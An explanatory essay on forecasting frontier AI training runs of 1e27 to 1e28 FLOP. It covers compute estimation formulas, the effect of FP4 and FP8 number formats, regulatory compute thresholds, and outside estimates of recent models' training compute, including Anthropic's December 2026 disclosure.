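# Forecasting AI Training Runs of 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, and What Four-Bit Arithmetic Adds

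## The arithmetic of a training run

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. The number of operations in 1e27 FLOP is a 1 followed by 27 zeros. Chip makers give the speed of their products in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

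Developers have increased the total because models trained with more computation tend to perform better. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP by outside estimates. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, is xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5e26 FLOP. A run of 1e27 FLOP would be about twice as large, and a run of 1e28 FLOP about twenty times as large.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training run is all the computation that produces one model, across both stages.

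There are two ways to work out how many FLOP a run took. One starts from the machines and the other from the model.

### Counting from the hardware

If you know which chips a developer used and for how long, the estimate is a multiplication:

**training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

Peak throughput is the speed the chip's maker states. Real runs fall well short of it because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or other chips, and because hardware fails. Utilization is the share of peak throughput that goes to useful training arithmetic, averaged over the run. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30–50%.

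The same page uses ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI built in 2020, as an example. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The V100 peaks at 125e12 FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. At 30% utilization, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, the total comes to 8.1e21 FLOP. The 30% is an assumption, while the other inputs are close to fact. If utilization had been 45%, the total would be 50% higher. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when the developer has disclosed enough of it.

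### Counting from the model

The second formula needs no information about chips:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 comes from following one token through one layer. A layer holds its parameters in a matrix and multiplies the incoming list of numbers by that matrix. It uses each parameter in one multiplication and adds the result to a running sum, so the forward pass, in which the model produces its prediction, takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses this count for the standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

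Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, counts the FLOP per token for a layer with *n* parameters. The forward pass takes 2*n*. The backward pass takes another matrix multiplication, and so another 2*n*, to work out how the error depends on the layer's input, which the layer before it needs in order to learn. It takes 2*n* more to work out how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, for a total of 6*n*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gets the same number in an appendix by counting one addition and one multiplication per parameter, then multiplying by three to allow for the backward pass.

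A multiplication followed by an addition is often a single instruction on the chip, and some software tools count it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, because chip makers' specifications usually do. Mixing the two conventions causes an error of a factor of two.

The formula's largest omission is part of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text. This part takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the formula with a fuller count for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and finds the fuller count higher by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 13% for the 13-billion one and 20% for the 70-billion one. The factor of 6 is therefore somewhat low, but for most closed models this error is small compared with the uncertainty in the parameter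 and token counts.

The calculation for RL has the same form but a larger multiplier. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides the compute for GRPO, a widely used RL method, into three parts. Generating tokens as the model attempts tasks takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Running those tokens through a reference model takes another 2, and training on them takes the usual 6. The total is 10 FLOP per active parameter per sampled token, although other RL methods will differ.

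The formula counts only active parameters, meaning those that each token uses. The distinction matters because many large models are mixture-of-experts models. In a dense model every token uses every parameter, but in a mixture-of-experts model some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The other experts require no arithmetic for that token, so a model with well over a trillion total parameters can need only as many FLOP as a much smaller dense model.

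### GPT-4, worked both ways

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so every figure here for that run is an outside estimate or a leak. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) dates the end of training to August 2022. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* gives about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips and about 2e25 FLOP for pretraining. It rounds the A100's peak in BF16, a 16-bit number format, from the 0.312e15 FLOP/s on Nvidia's datasheet to 0.3e15, for a cluster peak of 7.2e18 FLOP/s.

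At 35% utilization, the cluster delivers about 2.5e18 useful FLOP/s. Dividing the run's 2e25 FLOP by that rate gives 7.9 million seconds, or 92 days. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the duration at 90 to 100 days, which is consistent with this estimate.

*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that GPT-4 trained on about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days and used 2.15e25 FLOP, which requires 40–44% utilization. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of a 2023 leak, gives the same total with 25,000 chips at 32–36% utilization. Because different combinations of chip count and utilization can produce the same total, agreement on the total is weak evidence that either factor is right. Epoch AI estimates 2.1e25 FLOP from hardware and duration.

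The only token count available for the model side of the calculation is weak. It comes from Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software vendor's summary of the leaked figures, which gives about 13 trillion training tokens. Dividing 2.15e25 FLOP by 6 and by 13 trillion gives about 280 billion active parameters. This is consistent with Klu's statement that GPT-4 has over 1.8 trillion parameters and uses several hundred billion of them per query. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, likewise describe a model of more than a trillion parameters that does not use all of them at once. But the FLOP and token figures probably come from the same leak, and whoever compiled it may have calculated one from the other, so the check shows only that the figures are consistent with each other. Epoch AI's documentation cites GPT-4 as an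 example of an estimate based on secondhand reporting, a kind it typically labels "Speculative", with a 90% interval that runs a factor of 31 in each direction.

### What 1e27 FLOP buys

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters takes 6 trillion FLOP per token, so 1e27 FLOP is enough for about 170 trillion tokens of pretraining. *Slowdown After 2028* reports pretraining datasets of 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, so the run would have to go through a dataset of that size more than four times. This may be tolerable. The essay cites a 2023 experiment in which up to about five repetitions did nearly as well as the same amount of fresh text, although a commenter pointed out that the experiment used far smaller datasets. Epoch AI projects that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available for training by 2030,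 including images, audio and video.

A developer can also spend the same FLOP on a larger model and fewer tokens. The best ratio depends on the design. The essay cites Meta's finding of about 40 tokens per parameter for the dense Llama 3 405B. For mixture-of-experts models it extrapolates to about 120 tokens per active parameter when one parameter in eight is active, and 240 when one in thirty-two is. Those last two figures are guesses from smaller experiments. With the ratio fixed, the formula gives both the size of the model and the amount of text:

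| Tokens per active parameter | Pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP | Pretraining run of 1e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (dense) | 2.0 trillion active parameters, 82 trillion tokens | 6.5 trillion active parameters, 260 trillion tokens |
| 120 (1 in 8 active) | 1.2 trillion, 140 trillion | 3.7 trillion, 450 trillion |
| 240 (1 in 32 active) | 0.8 trillion, 200 trillion | 2.6 trillion, 630 trillion |

Ten times the FLOP makes both the model and its text about 3.2 times larger, because the two multiply.

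RL reduces the need for existing text because the model generates its own training tokens. Suppose the trillion-parameter run above spent half of its 1e27 FLOP on RL. At 10 FLOP per parameter per token, that half would cover about 50 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts, and pretraining would need only about 83 trillion tokens.

### Number formats

The chip stores each number in these calculations as a row of bits, and a number format is the rule for reading them. Floating-point formats divide the bits into three fields: a one-bit sign for plus or minus, an exponent that sets the scale as a power of two, and a mantissa that holds the digits. The digits determine where the number lies between one power of two and the next. For example, 5.3 is +1.325 × 2², so its mantissa is 1.325 and its exponent is 2.

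Bits in the exponent buy range, the distance between the smallest and largest values that the format can hold. Bits in the mantissa buy precision, meaning how close together neighbouring values lie. The formats that matter for current training are BF16, FP8 and FP4, with 16, 8 and 4 bits:

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours from 4 to 8 | 5.3 becomes |
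|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4e38 | 0.03 | 5.3125 |
| FP8 (the more precise variant) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

A second variant of FP8 has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, so it can represent values up to 57,344 but in coarser steps. FP16, an older alternative to BF16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. According to Nvidia, FP16 and BF16 run at the same speed on the A100, and sources often quote their speeds interchangeably.

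FP4 can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. A value of 0.01 rounds to zero, and 1,000 is out of range. Four-bit training therefore has to rescale its numbers, and NVFP4, Nvidia's FP4 format, does this by giving each small block of values a shared scaling factor.

Chips can process shorter numbers faster. Multiplying two floating-point numbers means multiplying their mantissas, and the circuit for that grows roughly with the square of the mantissa's length, so more multipliers for short numbers fit into the same silicon. The A100 shows the usual pattern, in which peak speed doubles when the number of bits halves. It peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in BF16, 624 trillion in INT8 and 1,248 trillion in INT4. INT8 and INT4 are integer formats, which have no exponent. The A100 offers neither FP8 nor FP4, but Nvidia's later chips also double their peak from 16-bit to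 8-bit floating point.

Shorter numbers also take less time to move. A trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes in BF16, 1 terabyte in FP8 and half a terabyte in FP4. Size matters because reading from memory is slow compared with arithmetic. The 80-gigabyte A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, or a trillion BF16 values, while its arithmetic units can perform 312 trillion operations per second. The chip therefore has to use each value it reads about 300 times to keep those units busy. Halving the number of bits doubles both the arithmetic rate and the number of values read per second, so the balance between them stays the same, provided that all the data is in the shorter format.

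The number format affects only the hardware formula, where it changes the peak FLOP/s. The same chips can deliver twice as many FLOP in three months in FP8 as in BF16. The model formula doesn't depend on format, so training a model with a trillion active parameters on 170 trillion tokens takes 1e27 FLOP in any format. If the model still learns as well, FP4 could let a given cluster finish that work sooner or complete a larger run in the same time. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for format, so its FLOP totals can mix operations of different widths.

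### The steps of an estimate

For a run that has not yet happened, nobody can look up any of the factors, and a forecaster has to estimate them in turn:

1. Decide which operations to count, including whether RL belongs in the total and how to compare FLOP in different formats.
2. Fix a starting point by finding out how much compute recent models used.
3. Read the peak throughput of the newest chips from their specifications, format by format.
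4. Establish how four-bit training works and whether the resulting model is as good as one from a wider format.
5. Find the speed that real runs reach, and from it the utilization.
6. Estimate how many chips a developer will give to one run, for how long and at what cost.
7. Multiply the factors together, carrying the uncertainty in each one through to a range for the total.

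## Choosing which operations to count

The phrase "1e27 FLOP" doesn't specify how many bits each operation works on or which stages of the work belong in the total. According to a history in verse in *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, a FLOP meant an operation on 64-bit numbers for about forty years. Chip designers then shortened the numbers to save power and gain speed, but the operations were still called FLOPs.

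A given model and dataset need the same number of operations in any format, so lower precision changes only how many a machine can do in the time available. A chip roughly matching Nvidia's Blackwell generation peaks at 2.5e15 FLOP/s in BF16, 5e15 in FP8 and 1e16 in FP4. At 40% utilization over 90 days, reaching 1e27 FLOP takes about 129,000 of these chips in BF16 and about 32,000 in FP4. A claim that a company "can do a 1e27 run" therefore means little unless the format is known.

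### One cluster, three totals

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of these chips for 90 days, with 40% utilization in every number format. In BF16, the cluster delivers 1e19 useful FLOP/s, or 7.8e25 FLOP over the run.

A raw count treats every operation as equal, so the cluster's total doubles each time the number of bits halves, to 1.6e26 FLOP in FP8 and 3.1e26 in FP4. Raw counting agrees with the model formula, which has no term for format, and two developers who train the same model on different chips get the same figure. The drawback is that if labs move from BF16 to FP4, their largest runs can grow fourfold on the same hardware, and a chart of raw totals can't distinguish this from buying four times as many chips.

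BF16-equivalent FLOP are the operations the same hardware would have done in BF16 in the same time. The cluster's total is 7.8e25 in all three formats, since the chips and the days are the same. This unit is better for measuring how much hardware went into a run, or for comparing an FP4 run with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on chips that support neither FP8 nor FP4. But the figure depends on the chip. Suppose a maker adds FP4 circuitry to the chip, raising its FP4 peak to 1.5e16 FLOP/s, six times its BF16 speed. A run of 3.1e26 FP4 operations comes to 7.8e25 BF16-equivalent FLOP on the original chip and 5.2e25 on the new one, for the same model and data.

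A bit-weighted count multiplies each operation by its number of bits. Dividing the result by 16 puts it on the BF16 scale, so that an FP4 operation counts as a quarter of a BF16 one on any chip. On the first chip this matches the BF16-equivalent count exactly, because the chip's speed doubles whenever the bits halve. On the second chip the two part company:

| Run of 90 days on 10,000 chips | Raw count | BF16-equivalent | Bit-weighted (bits ÷ 16) |
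|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7.8e25 | 7.8e25 | 7.8e25 |
| FP8 | 1.6e26 | 7.8e25 | 7.8e25 |
| FP4 | 3.1e26 | 7.8e25 | 7.8e25 |
| FP4, on the chip with extra FP4 circuitry | 4.7e26 | 7.8e25 | 1.2e26 |

The largest and smallest totals for one run differ by a factor of six.

A weight of a quarter is a rough convention. It is about right for moving an FP4 number but probably too high for multiplying one, because multiplier circuits shrink faster than the bit width does.

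For runs that mix formats, we also need to know what share of the operations uses each format. If the developer does 90% of the operations in FP4 and 10% in BF16, the BF16 operations each take four times as long and use 31% of the chips' time. The raw total on the first chip drops from 3.1e26 to 2.4e26 FLOP, while the BF16-equivalent total stays at 7.8e25.

US export controls use bit-weighting to rate chips. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, using whichever format gives the highest product. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, so its TPP is about 15,800. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a Commerce Department rule on rented compute, dated 16 November 2026, that requires suppliers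 to get a licence to ship chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth, or about 12 million TPP. Bit-weighting suits this purpose because a buyer can't lower a chip's rating by running it in a different format.

For a training run, the raw count reported with its number format is the most useful of the three. Anyone who knows the chip can convert it to the other two, but a BF16-equivalent figure alone isn't enough to recover it.

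### Counting chips

Some analysts count chips instead of operations, using the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) converts the "processing performance" of every AI chip into H100s, on the grounds that this performance matters most directly for training and is a strong proxy for running models too. Epoch AI uses the same unit for its database of chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) describes the unit as a comparison of each chip's performance with the H100's.

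That description doesn't specify the format, but the choice between BF16 and FP8 would hardly change the figure. Most of these chips, like the H100, run FP8 at twice their BF16 speed, so the example chip counts as 2.5 H100s in either format. In FP4 it would count as 5, because the H100 has no FP4 circuits and can't run FP4 faster than FP8. Without an FP4 speed for the H100 as a baseline, Epoch AI is unlikely to have counted in FP4. Multiplying H100-equivalents by the H100's BF16 speed should therefore give a fair estimate of BF16-equivalent capacity.

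The unit also suits estimates that start from electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's capacity by dividing the megawatts that the company adds each year among Nvidia's chips in proportion to that year's sales. It then uses the power that a typical server draws per chip to get the number of chips.

A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes GPU-hours as the basis for auditing AI companies. Each company would log every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, owner and purpose, convert the hours into a single unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish how much went to improving capabilities, serving customers and other uses. A third-party auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen argue that with extra safeguards the error could stay at about 6% even if the company tried to cheat.

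GPU-hours are easy to log, and an auditor can check them against the number of chips a company owns. They don't depend on number format or utilization, so an hour of a badly run job counts as much as an hour of an efficient one. That is reasonable for auditing how a company divides its resources, but it makes GPU-hours a poor measure of how much training took place. Number format still affects the ratios used to convert hours between types of chip, and Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose those ratios.

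### What the legal thresholds include

Lawmakers have mostly chosen raw operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, though they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

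California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 1e26 operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does the same. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced in January, uses California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March and that they take effect on 1 January 2027.

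| | EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidance | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 1e25 | More than 1e26 |
| Weights for precision | None, by explicit rule | None; integer and floating-point operations both count |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| RL | Included under a general rule, without being named | Included by name |
| Synthetic data | Included if private, along with discarded samples; public data excluded | No mention |
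| Evaluations, reward models, failed experiments | Excluded | No mention |

The Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that goes directly into updating its parameters. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger parent model. The guidance excludes the compute used to train the parent, so a small model can get much of its ability from a very large one and stay below the compute threshold.

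The choice of which RL operations to count can change a run's total substantially. The trillion-parameter model discussed earlier spends half of its 1e27 FLOP run on RL. The Commission's rule clearly covers the operations that train the model on its attempts. Generating the attempts almost certainly counts too, because it resembles generating private synthetic data. The guidance excludes only the training of auxiliary models, so it's unclear whether running the reference model counts. Running it takes 1e26 FLOP, which equals California's threshold.

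The Commission says developers should count every operation equally, whatever its numerical format. Any other rule would make its two permitted methods, the hardware formula and the model formula, disagree. The format still affects a hardware estimate, because a GPU's peak speed depends on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a small language model took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989e12 FLOP/s and 50% utilization, the total is 6.5e23 FLOP. Training in FP8 for the same GPU-hours at the same utilization would have given 1.3e24. That doubling is much larger than the 30% error the Commission allows in estimates.

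Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm can't know that figure and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 1e25 FLOP, or about 3.3e24.

California and New York count fine-tuning and RL along with the original run but give no method for measuring the compute. New York's Department of Financial Services may supply one, since it has broad power to make rules under the Act. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a research report for the Commission, also notes the lack of standard methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs.

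### How FP4 can carry a run over a threshold

Over 90 days, the 10,000-chip cluster delivers 7.8e25 FLOP in BF16, which is under the California and New York threshold. In FP4 it delivers 3.1e26 FLOP, about three times that threshold. Reaching the EU threshold in the same time takes about 1,300 of these chips in BF16 or about 320 in FP4.

Switching to FP4 takes a run over the threshold only if the developer uses the extra speed to train a larger model or process more tokens, which is the usual reason for wanting it. Under the law, the FP4 run then counts as four times the size of the BF16 run, whether or not an FP4 operation contributes as much to training as a BF16 operation.

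A threshold in money would avoid the problem, because renting a chip for an hour costs the same in any format. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included such a threshold. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 1e26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the example run costs about $65 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered it in either FP4 or BF16. New York's original RAISE Act also required more than $100 million in compute costs, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). A drawback of cost thresholds is that cloud prices change, so a run can fall below the line because chips got cheaper.

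### Anthropic's case for 1e25

Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government. The obligations would apply to developers that build models requiring more than 1e25 training FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The scope provisions don't address arithmetic precision or what counts as part of a training run. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) dates the proposal to 10 June.

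The main argument for a 1e25 threshold is that capable models can now be trained with less than 1e26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made this argument on 4 December, when he disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than that. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from a Chinese technology site, summarises his post. When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called 1e26 a starting point. McCandlish now expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. A company that asks for a rule likely to constrain it more than its competitors deserves some credence, but Anthropic can't see their figures, so its greater efficiency is only its own claim.

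His colleague Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, went further the same day. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, Kaplan argued that better algorithms now account for most gains in capability. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP on a single run. If he is right, this also counts against a 1e25 threshold, since the same progress would eventually let developers train capable models with less compute than that. Anthropic's framework allows for this and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later.

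*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) makes the broader objection that operations are an indirect measure of what a model can do, because distillation, better training data and more efficient designs let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. FP4, by contrast, lets a developer with modest hardware reach a high raw count. A fixed threshold can therefore both miss strong models and catch ordinary ones.

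Lowering the threshold would also bring in many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects forward from the compute estimates in Epoch AI's database for 2017 to 2023. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 1e25 FLOP (90% interval 103–306) and 81 above 1e26 (45–148). If outside estimates of training compute are too high, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests for its own models, both forecasts are probably too high as well. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exclude smaller companies from the 1e25 group, and would exclude more of them as FP4 makes 1e25 easier to reach.

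Compute thresholds were originally attractive because they spared smaller companies. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article on the AI policy news site Transformer, defended them as a cheap way to pick out the few models that deserve testing. It relied on the observation that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If Anthropic's figures are right, that pattern is no longer reliable, so a threshold can still screen out small developers but can't be trusted to catch every dangerous model. LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected any fixed number to go out of date and advised California to make its definitions quick and easy to update.

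Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. If the whole industry moved to FP4, the threshold would rise too. But a regulator could apply this rule only if it knew the size of the largest run, and most labs keep the size of their runs secret.

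## Finding out how much compute recent models used

The simplest way to forecast the compute of the next frontier run is to multiply the compute of a recent one by a growth rate, so any error in the starting figure carries over to the forecast. Developers seldom publish how much compute a run used. Epoch AI lists 33 models, released up to mid-2025, that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. Only one figure, 1e25 FLOP for Inflection AI's Inflection-2, comes directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI estimated the others from whatever the developers disclosed or from the models' test scores, and for several it gives no number.

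### Epoch AI's methods and their errors

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the size of its dataset, Epoch AI uses the model formula. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying 6 by its 405 billion parameters and about 16 trillion training tokens (about 40 per parameter) gives 3.9e25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.8e25. Epoch AI labels such estimates "high-precision", which is fair for pretraining. The later stages are harder to estimate, because a developer may publish the size of its pretraining dataset without saying how many tokens went into RL.

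Epoch AI estimates the training compute of GPT-4 and xAI's Grok models from the hardware. Its estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 is based on the training time, the chips available to xAI, and statements from the company and its owner, Elon Musk. Utilization and number format can each change such an estimate by up to about a factor of two. The share of a company's chips used for one run can change it far more, because outsiders often know roughly how many chips a company has but not whether the run used a quarter of them or a fortieth.

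Where a developer reveals neither the model nor the hardware, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It collects the scores of models with known compute on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions. For each test it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training FLOP and reads off the FLOP at which the curve reaches the new model's score. The estimate is the median over all the tests. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest:

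| Model left out | Known FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen 2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |

Across all the models tested, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model that scored well for the compute it used. The method overestimates the compute of efficient models like this one.

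The same problem grows with time because developers keep finding ways to reach a given score with fewer FLOP, so curves fitted to older models overstate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others and the method would probably have overestimated it. It also does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they use extra compute when they answer questions, which raises their scores without any extra training.

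Sometimes the only evidence of how much compute a model used is what it cost to train. In March 2025, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 1e26 model, though future models would be much bigger. From similar comments, Epoch AI estimated 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. The range is wide partly because "a few tens of millions" is vague and the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys varies. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $30 million pays for ten million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 1.4e25 FLOP in BF16 or 2.8e25 in FP8.

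### The main estimates and the growth trend

Epoch AI's figures for some well-known models, which don't adjust for number format, show how much the evidence varies.

| Model | Released | Epoch AI's estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Chips and duration |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3.6e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | Parameters and tokens |
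| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 (speculative) | Comparison with similar models |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | Chips, duration and xAI's statements |

The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low. An outside estimate based on hardware assumes that OpenAI used about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization for 90 days, those chips deliver 3.1e26 FLOP in BF16, about five times what the benchmark scores imply. Epoch AI also judges that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's ceiling is therefore between 6e25 and 3e26 FLOP, depending on which GPT-4.5 figure is right. A developer's newest model isn't necessarily its largest run.

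The growth trend depends on the largest runs. Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 23 months later, or about 5x growth a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a long-run rate of 4.6x a year. Growth in hardware spending on the largest run contributes a factor of about 3 to that rate, and cheaper computation and longer runs contribute the rest.

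The trend has been less smooth since Grok 3, which used 4.6e26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out five months later and used about 5e26, only a tenth more. If training compute grew 4.6x a year from Grok 3, it would reach about 8e27 by the start of 2027. Outside estimates for the largest models released in 2026 are several times lower than that.

### How outsiders arrived at 1.3e27 for Mythos

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Mythos in April 2026. A calculation posted on LessWrong around that time estimated its training compute at about 1.3e27 FLOP in FP8, starting from electricity:

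1. In late 2025, each leading AI company had roughly 1–2 gigawatts of computing capacity for research, training and serving customers combined. The calculation gives 300 megawatts of it to one training run.
2. That is enough power for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips.
3. The H100 peaks at 2e15 FLOP/s in FP8 and the Trainium 2 at 1.3e15, so either set of chips peaks at about 4e20 FLOP/s.
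4. At 40% utilization over three months, or 7.9 million seconds, the total is about 1.3e27 FLOP.

The chip speeds are public and the utilization is typical. The 300 megawatts is a guess, and it implies that Anthropic gave one run between 15% and 30% of its total capacity. The calculation also assumes that the run used FP8, on the grounds that Nvidia designed its newest chips to favour that format. In BF16 the same machines would have delivered about 6.3e26 FLOP.

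The author also considered whether Mythos was large enough to use this much compute well. At 120 training tokens per active parameter, a run of 1.3e27 FLOP suits a model with about 1.3 trillion active parameters, and Mythos was plausibly among the first models to approach that size. But Anthropic hasn't published the parameter count, so this shows only that the total is possible. Another analyst's guess of around 1e27 also started from Anthropic's overall compute supply, so it has the same weakness.

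### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026

Outsiders can check these estimates against the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models over time, which Jared Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's losses in November and suggested using them to pace AI development.

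Kaplan also wrote in his article that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Sam McCandlish made the same claim on X that day. The LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes his claim as covering "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic's article adds, "In many cases they used considerably less." The thread also reports that McCandlish confirmed in a later post that the totals include RL.

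The confirmation about RL matters because developers of reasoning models may spend much of their compute on it. If Anthropic had counted only pretraining, a model at 9e25 FLOP could easily have passed 1e26 in total.

"Most" leaves open how much compute the largest models used. Anthropic's 2026 releases range from the small Haiku 5.5 to the Mythos and Fable models, the largest it sells, so more than half could fall below 1e26 FLOP even if every one of the largest took several times that. At least some leading models must also be below that line, since Anthropic mentioned models that pushed the frontier, but it didn't say which. The claim covers only released models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's chart includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the one with the lowest loss is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally.

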